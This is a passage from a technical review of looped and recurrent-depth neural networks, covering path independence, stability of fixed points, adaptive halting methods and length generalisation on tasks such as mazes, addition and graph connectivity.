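In practice they use larger batches of inputs. The procedure resembles the test in which Bansal and colleagues gave a maze solver the state from another maze, but it compares hidden states rather than answers. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the states, so networks whose states differ in scale can be compared. A high score alone doesn't mean a network is useful, because one that ignored its input and always ended in the same state would score 1. The hypothesis therefore applies only to networks that fit the training data.

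Anil and colleagues trained many networks on prefix sums and mazes, varying their depth, their solver and how they computed gradients, among other things. When the networks ran for long enough, a network's average path-independence score correlated strongly with its accuracy on a mixture of training-size and harder problems. Extra iterations improved the path-independent networks but made the path-dependent ones worse, even on training-size problems.

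For the best prefix-sum networks, the score also helped predict whether individual answers were correct. Answers tended to be right when different starting states led to the same end state, and wrong otherwise. A user could run this check without knowing the right answer.

### Searching for a bad starting state

Swapping end states tests only a few of the possible starting states. For a harder test, Anil and colleagues used an optimiser to search for starting states that would make the direction of the network's end state differ as much as possible from usual. They put no limit on how unusual the starting states could be. The table shows results on 13×13 mazes and 64-bit strings.

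| Network | Score, usual start | Accuracy, usual start | Score, adversarial start | Accuracy, adversarial start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.12% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Mazes, path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Prefix sums, path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.66% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Prefix sums, path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

The path-dependent maze solver solved most mazes from its usual starting state, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the weakness that the attack exposed. On prefix sums, the path-dependent network ran for up to 11 iterations, the setting at which its accuracy peaked, while the path-independent one ran for up to 500. The search cannot prove that the path-independent networks have no harmful starting state, and Anil and colleagues acknowledge that none of their measures can verify path independence across all possible states.

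When the starting state changes, the path-dependent networks fail because training fitted them to one start, as the graph account of capability in the first section predicts. The path-independent networks still reach the same end state, which matches the trajectory account. All four networks have tied weights and input injection, so the architecture alone does not determine which account fits.

Path independence and accuracy could be correlated because a third factor affects both, so Anil and colleagues also tried to change path independence directly. They took the training set-ups of 12 prefix-sum networks and retrained them in three ways.

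- In the first, half of the examples in each batch started from zeros and half from random noise. They kept the zeros because testing starts from zeros.
- In the second, the number of iterations varied at random during training.
- In the third, an extra term in the loss penalised the network when different random starts led to similar end states.

The first two changes raised both the score and the accuracy, on both training-length and longer strings. The penalty lowered both, and the penalised networks stayed on the same trend line as the others. This is better evidence of a causal link than the original correlation, but it isn't conclusive, because random starts and depths also expose the block to a wider range of states, which might improve accuracy in some other way.

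### Different end states, same answers

Anil and colleagues ran one trained maze network with both plain iteration and Broyden's method. The two runs ended in different limit cycles instead of settling at a fixed point, but accuracy was 99.98% with plain iteration and 99.97% with Broyden's method.

The two runs used the same weights but carried out different operations, because Broyden's method adds its own calculations between applications of the block. Both runs ended in states that the head decoded into the correct answer. The ability therefore did not depend on repeating the sequence of operations used in training, following an exact path, or reaching one particular final state. This narrows the trajectory account to a claim about the region where the states end up. A defender of the parameter account can reply that the unchanged weights determined that region.

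A solver that is too restricted can hide an ability that a network has. Knutson and colleagues found that an equilibrium maze network from Anil and colleagues failed on every 49×49 maze when they limited Broyden's method to 40 stored states, apparently the original setting. With the same weights and a limit of 1,000, the network performed well.

Anil and colleagues also trained some unrolled networks with only five layers, starting half of the examples from random noise. At that depth, the states were far from converging, and accuracy was poor even on problems of the training size. When the same networks ran for many more iterations at test time, their states converged and their accuracy was perfect.

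The same separation appeared in an equilibrium model trained on mazes with a low-compute approximation to the implicit gradient. Its residual, the size of f(x, z) − z, was 11.83 on 9×9 mazes, a sign that it had not converged in training. On 25×25 mazes, the residual was 0.016 and accuracy was 99.88%. A model trained with the full implicit gradient had residuals of 1.4 and 0.011 on the same two maze sizes.

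The five-layer networks did not solve the task at the depth used in training. Their weights already contained a useful rule, but it helped only when the networks ran for more iterations. Judged by their accuracy at the training depth, these networks would have seemed to have failed to learn.

### Mazes that are harder in other ways

Mazes can be harder in ways other than size. Knutson and colleagues tested two published solvers, each with 0.78 million parameters, along three dimensions of difficulty. The solvers were a deep-thinking network from Bansal and colleagues, with input injection and the progressive loss, and the equilibrium network from Anil and colleagues. Both had been trained on 9×9 mazes that had no cycles and always started at a dead end.

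Maze size caused the least trouble. With 3,000 iterations, the deep-thinking network solved every test maze up to 99×99. The equilibrium network was nearly perfect on smaller mazes, but its accuracy fell above 59×59. Its accuracy was the same at 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so running it longer would probably not have helped.

Moving the start away from a dead end lowered accuracy more, although the change looks trivial. On 9×9 mazes, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for the deep-thinking network and to 94% for the equilibrium network. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, but rose with the number of open squares next to the start. Mistakes were often in the start square or right beside it, and more iterations did not correct them.

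Both networks became much less accurate when the mazes included cycles, which allow more than one route. Running beyond 30 iterations again did not help.

The deep-thinking network's failures on mazes with cycles suggest that it had learned something like dead-end filling. This simple method blocks off every dead end except the start and finish, then repeats this as new dead ends appear. In a maze without cycles, only the solution remains. A cycle contains no dead ends, so the method leaves it in place however long it runs. Knutson and colleagues found that the network's output matched this method's on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including some where both were wrong.

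These mazes all started from a dead end. Dead-end filling also works from other starts, but the network often failed on those, so it had learned only an approximation of the method. The equilibrium network's outputs looked similar, but their paths were often missing segments.

When Knutson and colleagues gave each wall in the training mazes a 1% chance of being removed, which creates occasional cycles, overall accuracy jumped. But as they added more cycles, the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Knutson and colleagues could not match these networks' behaviour to any known algorithm.

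They also examined where the hidden states ended up by analyzing iterations 3,001 to 3,400 on 100 standard mazes of each size. They classified the results with topological data analysis, which counts the separate clusters and loops in a set of points. On 9×9 mazes, the deep-thinking network reached a fixed point in 15 cases and alternated between two states in 79. On mazes from 19×19 to 59×59, it never reached a fixed point, and it alternated between two states on at least 88 of the 100 mazes of each size. In a few other cases, it jumped back and forth between two separate loops of states.

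None of this affected accuracy. The deep-thinking network solved all of its mazes, while the equilibrium network reached a fixed point on every maze and still got some large ones wrong. Alternation can be harmless because a hidden state contains many more numbers than the answer, so the head can map both states to the same path. But it causes a practical problem for programs that stop once the state no longer changes, because the state never stops changing.

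### When a fixed point is reachable and useful

Contraction guarantees convergence from every starting state, but many trained networks don't provide that guarantee. Labovich analyses a weaker condition that applies only near a fixed point. The condition uses the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each number in the next state responds to each number in the current one. The size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue, called the spectral radius, determines whether small errors eventually shrink or grow. If it is below 1 at a fixed point, nearby states move towards that point. In the earlier one-number example, the spectral radius is the slope, 0.9.

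Labovich sets out three requirements, which he calls axes of stability.

- The fixed point must attract nearby states.
- It must depend on the input in a meaningful way.
- The weights that achieve this must occupy a broad region of the possible settings, because training is unlikely to find or stay within a narrow one.

Without input injection, the second requirement largely fails, as the previous section explained. With it, Labovich proves that an attracting fixed point changes smoothly with the input. For a one-number state, the rate of change is

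dz*/dx = (∂f/∂x) / (1 − ∂f/∂z).

In the example this is 1/0.1 = 10, so raising x from 1 to 1.1 moves the fixed point from 10 to 11. Small changes in the starting state don't change where the loop settles.

Outer normalisation makes the first requirement easier to meet. It rescales the state at the end of an iteration or regulates how much each update changes it. In one Sudoku network that had settled, the spectral radius was 0.96, but it rose to 5.59 when Labovich calculated it at the same states without the rescaling.

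To test the theory, Labovich trained transformers with a single looped layer, using up to 30 iterations, and then ran them for 500 iterations on harder problems. The Sudoku networks trained on puzzles that are fairly easy for a standard solver, and the chess networks trained on puzzles rated below 1,600. The table shows each type of network's best average accuracy on the harder problems across several training settings, with ten runs per setting.

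| Network | 512-bit strings | Hard Sudoku | Hard chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, no injection | 0% | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| Looped, injection | 95.6% | 21.3% | 36.8% |
| Looped, injection and outer normalisation | 99.9% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| 15 separate layers | not compared | 0.2% | 40.5% |

The looped networks ranked in the order the theory predicts on all three tasks. Looping helped greatly on Sudoku but hardly at all on chess, where 15 separate layers did almost as well. Results varied widely between runs in some settings, and high learning rates often made training fail.

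A stable network can still give wrong answers, because the stability condition only describes how states move near a fixed point, and the head may read a wrong solution there. Two of the Sudoku networks settled on four of five test puzzles, with spectral radii of 0.97 and 0.93, yet solved 0.0% of the hard puzzles. Training had probably failed, since single-layer networks with the same design and learning rate averaged only 6.4% on easy puzzles. The most accurate network in the same comparison solved 37.1% of the hard puzzles but settled on only two of five test puzzles. Five puzzles per network is a very small sample, but these results do not support using convergence as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

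Labovich counts only a correct fixed point as success, arguing that nothing else lets a network run indefinitely without losing its answer. The deep-thinking maze solver is a counterexample, because it alternated between two states for hundreds of iterations and kept outputting the correct path. A limit cycle is as safe as a fixed point if the output head decodes the correct answer from every state in the cycle.

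The theory also doesn't establish how close to a fixed point the loop must start to converge to it. The rule z → (3z − z³)/2 has attracting fixed points at 1 and −1. Starting at 0.5 gives about 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98, approaching 1, while starting at −0.5 gives the negatives of these values, approaching −1. Both fixed points meet the stability condition, but the starting state determines which one the loop reaches. Detecting such path dependence requires starting the network from distant states, as in the Asymptotic Alignment score.

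## Universal Transformers and looped transformers on addition and other string tasks

An equilibrium model stops iterating when its hidden state settles. Looped transformers that work on strings of digits or letters often use other stopping rules. A researcher may fix the number of iterations, tie it to the length of the string, or train the network to choose it. In several of the studies below, the stopping rule also affected what the looped block learned.

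In *Universal Transformers* (2018), Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues built an early recurrent-depth network. Its hidden state is a table with one vector for each symbol in the string. At every step, the same block rewrites the whole table in two stages.

1. Attention lets each position collect information from all the others, in proportions that depend on their current contents.
2. A transition function, a small network that is the same for every position, then rewrites each vector separately.

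If H(t) is the table after t steps, the update is

A(t) = Norm(S + Attention(S)), where S = H(t − 1) + P(t),

H(t) = Norm(A(t) + Transition(A(t))).

Norm rescales each vector, and P(t) is a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values that encodes each symbol's position and the step number. The string enters this loop only once, as H(0), so there is no input injection. A second loop of similar design then produces the output one symbol at a time.

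A Universal Transformer can run more steps on longer strings, so it can represent procedures that process every symbol in turn, whatever the string's length. Training may still not find weights that implement them.

### Adding up halting values

Dehghani and colleagues also tested a version that sets its own number of steps, using a method from *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016). Graves gave a recurrent network an extra output, called the halting unit, that produces a number between 0 and 1 after every step. The network sums these numbers and stops once the total reaches 0.99. Its answer is an average of the outputs from all the steps, each weighted by its halting value, except that the last step gets whatever weight brings the total to 1.

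| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight | Output at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In this made-up example, the total passes 0.99 at the fourth step, when 0.2 of the weight is left. The answer is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 0.70, although the fourth step's own output was 1.0. The threshold is just below 1 because a halting value can approach 1 but never reach it, so a threshold of exactly 1 would require at least two steps for every input.

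Such a network tends to run for as long as it can unless training penalizes extra steps. Graves added a penalty to the training loss proportional to the number of steps plus the remainder, which is 4 + 0.2 in this example. The number of steps changes only in jumps, so training works by lowering the remainder. For example, raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.15 lowers the remainder to 0.15, and further increases eventually end the run one step earlier. The results were sensitive to the size of the penalty, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it.

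One of Graves's tests was parity, which asks whether a list contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network received all 64 elements at once. Without adaptive steps, its error rate was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive steps and a small enough time penalty, the average error fell below 5%, and the number of steps grew roughly in line with the number of elements that mattered. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one step per digit. These tests show that a network can learn to use more steps on harder inputs, but they don't test extrapolation because they covered the same range of difficulty as the training data.

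In the Universal Transformer, each position keeps its own running total. When a position halts, its vector stays fixed while the other positions continue. On a set of questions about short stories, the average number of steps was 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three.

On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the halting version averaged 8.2 steps and reached a perplexity of 142 (lower is better). Versions with a fixed number of steps scored 319 with six steps, 202 with eight and 239 with nine, so the number of steps alone doesn't explain the improvement. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that halting may act as a regulariser, a constraint that improves what the network learns.

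### Strings ten times as long

Dehghani and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse and add decimal strings of length 40, then tested how well the networks extrapolated to length 400. During training, they numbered the positions from a random starting point to encourage rules that depend on relative position. The table gives the share of correct symbols, then the share of strings with no errors. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time.

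| Network | Copy | Reverse | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45%, 9% | 66%, 11% | 8%, 0% |
| Transformer | 53%, 3% | 13%, 6% | 7%, 0% |
| Universal Transformer | 91%, 35% | 96%, 46% | 34%, 2% |
| Neural GPU | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The Universal Transformer clearly beat the standard Transformer, but it got most of the long strings wrong. On addition, it almost never got the whole answer right. The Neural GPU's perfect scores in an earlier study show that a looped network can solve all three tasks at this length. However, unlike the other models, the Neural GPU was trained with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

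The comparison also doesn't show that extra iterations caused the gain, because it doesn't run the same trained weights for different numbers of steps. Sharing weights across layers can improve extrapolation even at a fixed depth, as the ALBERT results in the first section showed. Dehghani and colleagues also report perfect copying and reversing, but on a separate benchmark with strings of at most 55 symbols.

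### Why a step number may get in the way

Because P(t) includes a step signal, the block applies a slightly different rule at each step. The signal's fastest-changing component adds roughly sin(t), which is −0.28 at step 6 and 0.66 at step 7, so a state that the block leaves unchanged at one step will usually change at the next. For example, the rule s → (s + x)/2 from the section on deep-thinking networks settles at x, but s → (s + x)/2 + sin(t) never settles.

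A step number also lets a block learn different behaviour for different steps. A block trained for six steps could work out carries during the first five and write the answer at the sixth. That training would not determine what the block does at step 60, when the step signal contains combinations of values absent from training. A block without a step number computes only from its current state and perhaps the input, so it treats the sixtieth pass like any other pass that starts from the same state.

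Training could still produce a block that ignores the signal, and a step count may help on tasks that must stop at a particular moment. Graves used a much weaker signal, a flag that marks only the first step, which lets the network tell a new input from a repeated one.

### A distribution over stopping times

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, interpret the halting value λₙ as the probability of stopping at step n if the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at that step is then

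pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ₋₁).

The halting values in the table above give probabilities of 0.10, 0.27, 0.25 and 0.19 for stopping at the first four steps, which leaves 0.19 for later steps. At test time, the network randomly stops or continues after each step, according to these probabilities, and returns the output from its last step.

Graves's method averages the outputs and measures the error of that average, whereas PonderNet measures the error at every step and averages the errors, weighted by pₙ, the probability of stopping at step n. Any step with a good chance of being the last therefore has to produce a usable answer by itself. A second term in the loss keeps the stopping probabilities close to a chosen distribution, which sets a typical number of steps and preserves some chance of stopping at every step.

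Banino and colleagues tested extrapolation on parity, using lists of 96 elements. The training lists had 1 to 48 non-zero elements, and the test lists had 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect on the test, while Graves's method did no better than chance. PonderNet averaged 5 steps, compared with about 3 in an ordinary parity test. It therefore extrapolated to harder instances with a learned stopping rule, but over a very short loop. To process at least 49 non-zero elements in five steps, the network must have handled many at once, which was possible because its hidden layer received the whole list at every step.

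### Repeating one operation

In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) asked which string tasks suit a looped transformer. They started from RASP-L, a small programming language without loops whose programs a fixed-depth transformer can carry out. Earlier research had found that transformers often extrapolate to longer strings on tasks with a known RASP-L program. Transformers tend to fail at this on addition, parity and copying strings with repeated symbols, which have no known RASP-L program when the network writes its answer one symbol at a time.

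Fan and colleagues define a wider class, n-RASP-L, by adding a loop. A task belongs to it if a program can solve a problem of length n by preparing the input, repeating one RASP-L operation T(n) times and then processing the output. The operation is the same for every n. Parity and copying need n repetitions, and addition needs n + 1.

For binary addition, the repeated operation adds each column without carrying, then moves the carries one place left for the next repetition to add. Here it is for 11 + 01 (3 + 1 in decimal), padded to three digits.

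| Repetition | Sum without carries | Carries, moved one place left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 011 | 001 |
| 1 | 010 | 010 |
| 2 | 000 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 000 |

The starting row holds the two numbers. After three repetitions there are no carries left, and the answer is 100 in binary, or 4. A longer sum needs more repetitions because a carry may have to travel further.

Fan and colleagues' looped transformer has a block of one to four layers, depending on the task. It receives the input again at every iteration and produces the whole answer at once. It has no position signals or step number. In training, they gave the model the correct answer to each problem and set the number of iterations equal to the problem's length. The loss depended only on the output after the last iteration.

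The mixture of lengths provides some indirect guidance, because the same weights must produce a correct answer after seven passes on a problem of length 7 and after eight passes on a problem of length 8. A block that handles all these lengths by repeating one operation has a good chance of also working at length 30.

Fan and colleagues trained on problems of up to about 20 digits, starting with the shortest and gradually adding longer ones. On parity, accuracy remained near perfect beyond 40 digits. On addition and copying, it was almost perfect at ten digits beyond the longest training problems, where ordinary transformers that wrote one symbol at a time failed. A version that always looped its shared weights 20 times, and also wrote one symbol at a time, did better than the ordinary transformer on addition and copying but worse than the full method. These results are averages over five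 training runs.

### Stopping at the most confident answer

In those tests, the network ran for the known number of iterations. Fan and colleagues also tried a rule that doesn't need this number. The network runs up to a maximum number of iterations, and after each one the rule measures the network's confidence in its current answer by the average loss, which is lower when confidence is higher. For a two-symbol answer, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of about 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.98 give about 0.015. The rule picks the iteration with the lowest loss, without using the correct answer.

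This worked well when Fan and colleagues chose one iteration for all test problems of a given length. On addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, choosing separately for each problem worked almost as well, and the trained networks kept the correct answer for several further iterations. On parity and counting the 1s in a string, the networks did not settle on an answer, and choosing separately worked less well.

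On parity, training produced a different program from the one Fan and colleagues wrote. Their program moves the string past the answer position one bit at a time and flips the answer at each 1. After the last bit, only zeros arrive, so the answer stays the same. The trained network had enough capacity for that program, but its answer still changed after that point.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examined the internal operations of small looped transformers trained to follow up to 12 relations through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. On longer inputs, the models kept using the same circuit, which selects the next relation and moves to the next entity. When the researchers replaced one component of the state at the 14th relation of a 20-relation input, accuracy at that point fell to 9.4%. The circuit's parts thus still functioned beyond the training length, which is stronger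 evidence that the models reuse an operation than a correct final answer.

### The same training with different results

Five training runs are too few to show how often a method succeeds. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues used Fan and colleagues' architecture with a three-layer block and trained 32 networks per training method on binary addition. They trained the networks on problems with fewer than 20 digits and tested them on problems with 20 to 60.

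Among looped networks that did similarly well at the training lengths, some remained accurate on much longer sums, while others failed soon after 20 digits. Kuo and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy across runs at each test length, then averaged it over the lengths. With accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.087 for networks trained with 20 loops on every problem and 0.122 for networks trained with one loop per digit. It was 0.009 for ordinary transformers with 3 layers and 0.005 for those with 60. The ordinary transformers were consistent mainly because they all did badly on longer sums.

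The variation came from both the order of the training data and the initial weights. When runs shared the same initial weights and differed only in data order, the spread was about 0.09 with 20 loops and 0.16 with one loop per digit. It was about the same when runs shared the same data order and differed only in initial weights.

Networks trained by the same method all have the same computation graph at a given loop count, so the graph can't explain why some extrapolate and others collapse. The difference must come from the learned weights or the trajectories they produce, and this comparison doesn't show which.

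These results are also less encouraging than those of Fan and colleagues. With one loop per digit, average accuracy was at least 90% at 20 digits but below 90% at 25, even though an answer counted as correct if it was right at any of many iterations. Differences in training may explain part of the gap, since Kuo and colleagues do not list a gradual increase in problem length among their settings.

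### What the best iteration conceals

To get the accuracy figures behind this spread, Kuo and colleagues checked the answer to each problem of length n after every iteration from 1 to n + 2, and counted the problem as solved if any of those answers was correct. This is a reasonable test of whether the loop ever reaches the answer, but nobody could use it in practice, because picking the right iteration requires knowing the answer.

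Suppose a network solves one sum only at iteration 18, another only at iteration 22 and a third only at iteration 25. Its accuracy is 100% if we choose the best iteration for each sum in hindsight, but at most 33% if we stop at the same iteration for all three. Choosing in hindsight also hides overthinking, because a correct answer that appears once and then vanishes counts as much as one that stays. The same caution applies to the best-iteration figures from Bansal and colleagues.

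On the task of listing a string's distinct symbols, networks trained with 20 loops scored 66.1% when the stopping iteration was chosen with hindsight, but 24.4% when they stopped at iteration 20. Part of this gap comes from running fewer iterations, since the hindsight search covered up to 62 iterations on the longest problems.

### Training with a range of loop counts

Kuo and colleagues traced the instability to the fixed link between problem length and loop count. If a 12-digit sum always gets 12 loops in training, the block only has to produce the right answer after the 12th. They instead chose the loop count at random, within five of the problem's length and up to a maximum of 20. The block might then have to solve the same 12-digit sum in 7 loops in one training step and 17 in another.

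The standard deviation across runs of overall accuracy on the longer sums fell from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points. (This measure averages over test lengths before comparing runs, so its values differ from those above.) The answers also changed less from one iteration to the next, and the networks were accurate over a wider, though still finite, range of loop counts. A window of ten on either side gave lower accuracy than a window of five.

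Their explanation is that the weight changes from training at neighbouring loop counts have a common part and a part specific to each count. Averaging over several counts preserves the common part and cancels some of the rest. To test this directly, they averaged the loss over every count in the window instead of drawing counts at random. The spread fell further, to 3.9 points, but accuracy with hindsight was 27.6%, compared with 30.9% for random counts. Stability therefore came from training at several depths and didn't require random sampling. The common part may also belong to a procedure that doesn't extrapolate, so greater stability doesn't necessarily bring higher accuracy.

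### Learning when to stop

The last method, RL-Halting, replaces the fixed window with a stopping distribution that the network learns by trial and error. One training step works as follows.

1. Run the block for 20 iterations. After each one, a small additional layer reads the average of the hidden state over all positions and gives a probability of stopping there, as in PonderNet.
2. Draw one stopping time from the resulting distribution.
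3. Measure the error of the answer at that iteration only, and adjust the block's weights to reduce it.
4. Compare the error with a running average of recent errors. If it is lower, make that stopping time more likely, and if it is higher, make it less likely.
5. Add a small reward for keeping the distribution spread out.

For example, if the running average is 0.5 and the answer at iteration 12 has an error of 0.2, step 4 makes stopping at iteration 12 more likely for similar problems. This adjustment changes only the small stopping layer, but it affects the block indirectly because the stopping layer determines which iterations supply the block's training errors.

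At test time, the network stops at the most probable iteration, up to a limit of 30. The table shows accuracy on problems of length 20 to 60 under each method's own stopping rule, with the hindsight figure in brackets. The bracket task uses strings of nested brackets.

| Loops in training | Addition | Brackets | Distinct symbols | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8% (34.2%) | 51.8% (84.6%) | 24.4% (66.1%) | 33.0% (62.3%) |
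| Equal to length | 14.3% (22.1%) | 34.2% (66.6%) | 64.5% (78.5%) | 43.8% (68.7%) |
| Within 5 of length | 29.6% (30.9%) | 85.4% (88.2%) | 68.8% (73.2%) | 54.4% (55.9%) |
| Learned | 39.2% (45.0%) | 93.2% (97.5%) | 77.5% (82.8%) | 41.3% (43.2%) |

Learned stopping gave the highest accuracy on three of the four tasks, with or without hindsight, and the smallest spread between runs on all four. On addition, the spread was 2.7 points, and the preferred stopping time was later for longer sums. The method doesn't save computation in training, since it always runs all 20 iterations.

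On copying, the learned rule was equally consistent, with a spread of 2.7 points, but less accurate than random loop counts. Its runs had reliably settled on a procedure that extrapolates poorly. Judging methods in hindsight would also have led to the wrong choice here, because loop counts equal to the length look best in hindsight, while random counts work best under a usable stopping rule.

Accuracy depends heavily on how the stopping rule is trained. On addition, a version trained with PonderNet's weighted loss scored 29.4% with hindsight and had a spread of 15.1 points, often because it concentrated on nearly a single stopping time. RL-Halting had a similar problem without the reward in step 5, and its accuracy with hindsight fell from 45.0% to 12.5%. A reward 100 times the usual size lowered it to 31.4%. Cutting the maximum number of training loops from 20 to 10 did not hurt accuracy,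 which was 48.7%, but a maximum of 5 lowered it to 26.3%.

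## Graph connectivity and the limited range in which extra loops help

On binary addition, looped transformers stayed accurate over a limited range of loop counts, and researchers found the limits of that range only by testing. Graph connectivity is simple enough that both limits can be calculated. Yang and colleagues trained a looped block to decide which vertices of a graph are connected, froze its weights, and calculated how many loops a harder graph needs and how many are too many. They call this range the extrapolation window. Earlier proofs about what looped transformers can compute assumed a fixed loop count, as Labovich points out, so they didn't address how many loops a harder graph needs or can tolerate.

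### Power iteration

The calculation uses power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction, but an eigenvector only changes length, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Power iteration multiplies a vector by the matrix, rescales the result, and repeats.

For example, suppose each iteration turns (a, b) into (1.9a + 0.1b, 0.1a + 1.9b). This multiplies (1, 1) by 2 and (1, −1) by 1.8. The starting vector (1, 0) is half the sum of these two vectors, and with each iteration its (1, −1) part shrinks by 10% relative to its (1, 1) part. If we rescale the numbers to sum to 1 each time, the sequence runs (0.95, 0.05), (0.905, 0.095), (0.8645, 0.1355) and approaches (0.5, 0.5), which points along (1, 1). Without rescaling, the numbers would grow to several trillion within 44 iterations.

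A loop can therefore carry out power iteration by repeating a fixed linear update followed by normalisation. It converges to the same direction from almost any starting vector, failing only if that vector has no component along the dominant eigenvector.

The number of iterations depends on the ratio between the two largest eigenvalues. If each iteration multiplies the error by 0.9, n iterations multiply it by 0.9ⁿ, and reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes log 0.01 / log 0.9, or about 44 iterations. If the second eigenvalue were 1.98 instead of 1.8, each iteration would multiply the error by 0.99, and the same reduction would take about 458 iterations. The harder instance needs more iterations of the same procedure to reach the same accuracy.

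### A transformer that learns power iteration

Wu, Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method*, prove that training can produce this algorithm. Their network receives a set of data points and a random starting vector a, and has to find the leading principal component, roughly the direction along which the points spread most. The loss measures only how far the final output is from the correct direction. Training leads to the update

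a → (a + cMa) / ‖a + cMa‖,

where M is a matrix computed from the data points and c is the product of two learned numbers. Because normalisation discards the length of the output, nothing stops c from growing. As it grows, the first term fades and each loop approaches one power iteration. The error after L loops then shrinks in proportion to (λ₂/λ₁)^L, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of M.

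Wu and colleagues also trained single layers to imitate one power iteration. Without normalisation, c settles at a finite value, and each loop leaves (1 + cλ₂)/(1 + cλ₁) of the error. If λ₁ is 10, λ₂ is 9 and c is 0.1, that fraction is 0.95 instead of 0.9, and reducing the error to 1% of its initial size takes about 90 loops instead of 44.

The paper's proof that gradient descent selects power iteration assumes attention without softmax, data whose distribution looks the same after any rotation, and special starting weights. Under these conditions, symmetry leaves training only two numbers to adjust, so training could not have produced very different algorithms. The paper nevertheless describes its main result as gradient descent selecting power iteration from among many possible algorithms. The experiments used the same starting weights with 16-dimensional synthetic data, and looped trained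 layers up to 25 times.

In this network, extra loops never do harm. The data points stay unchanged in the hidden state alongside a, so every loop can use them again, much as with input injection. Yang and colleagues' block lacks this protection against harm from extra loops.

### Connectivity in powers of three

The task is to label every pair of vertices in a graph as connected or not, and an answer is correct only if every label is. The input is a matrix P that describes an averaging rule. At each step, every vertex replaces its number with a weighted average that gives at least half the weight to its own number and an equal small weight to each neighbour's. Repeating the rule evens out the numbers within each connected component but never mixes numbers from different components. After enough steps k, the matrix P^k has positive entries for connected pairs and zeros for the rest.

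How quickly the numbers even out depends on ρ, the largest eigenvalue of P below 1. This eigenvalue is about 0.90 for a path of five vertices and 0.99 for a path of 16, so the paths correspond roughly to the 44 and 458 steps above.

The hidden state H starts as P. On each loop, attention compares and combines the rows of H, and normalisation makes each row sum to 1. With the trained weights, an idealised loop cubes H. The state therefore goes from P to P³, P⁹ and P²⁷, and T loops carry out 3^T averaging steps. At least 44 averaging steps require four loops, which provide 81, and at least 458 require six, which provide 729.

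Yang and colleagues trained the block with K loops, computing the loss from the final state only, and then ran it for T > K loops. They scored each pair of vertices by dividing the pair's entry by the geometric mean of the two vertices' diagonal entries, and labelled the pair connected if the score exceeded a threshold, ½ in the experiments. In one experiment, they trained with three loops on eight separate paths of four vertices and tested on two separate paths of 16. With six loops, the model labelled every pair correctly. It missed real connections when run for too few loops and reported false ones when run for too many.

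The lower edge of the window is what they call the graph's hardness. With a threshold of ½, it is

log₃[ log(3s) / (−log ρ) ],

where s is the number of vertices in the largest component. The fraction is the number of averaging steps needed, and the outer logarithm converts steps into loops. Larger components need a smaller error because their numbers are spread more thinly. The hardness is 2.5 for the four-vertex path and 5.5 for the 16-vertex path, so success is guaranteed from three and six loops respectively, up to the point where false connections begin.

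### Why false connections appear

If the trained block computed exact powers of P, it could run for ever without losing the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that it computes something slightly different:

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E).

E is a table whose entries are all 1/N, where N is the number of vertices, so it treats all pairs of vertices alike. Everything the block learned reduces to a single number, γ. The formula gives exact powers when γ is 1, but when γ is below 1, the state loses information about the graph with every loop and approaches E.

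Training chooses a γ just below 1 because K loops leave the averaging unfinished. Let q be the multiplier in front of the bracket after K loops. The loss is

½[κ(1 − q)² + δq²],

where κ is the average number of components beyond the first and δ is the average squared error left after 3^K averaging steps. The first term penalises blurring separate components together. The second penalises keeping the unfinished part of the averaging. The best compromise is q = κ/(κ + δ).

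In the four-vertex example, κ is 7 and δ is about 0.0015, so q is 0.9998. The loss is negligible at three loops, but the exponent roughly triples with each further loop. For a fully trained block, the formula gives these values on the two 16-vertex paths.

| Loops | Graph information kept | Score of an unconnected pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.98% | 0.00 |
| 6 | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| 9 | 84.6% | 0.08 |
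| 10 | 60.5% | 0.25 |
| 11 | 22.2% | 0.64 |
| 12 | 1.1% | 0.98 |

At the eleventh loop, unconnected pairs cross the threshold of ½, so the block labels every pair connected. The hidden state converges to E, which is the same for every graph of that size. Because the block receives the graph only once, as the starting state, it cannot recover the graph afterward.

### How training moves the upper edge

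The lower end of the range depends only on the test graph and the threshold, so training cannot change it. The upper end depends on K, δ/κ, and the size of the test graph's largest component relative to the whole graph.

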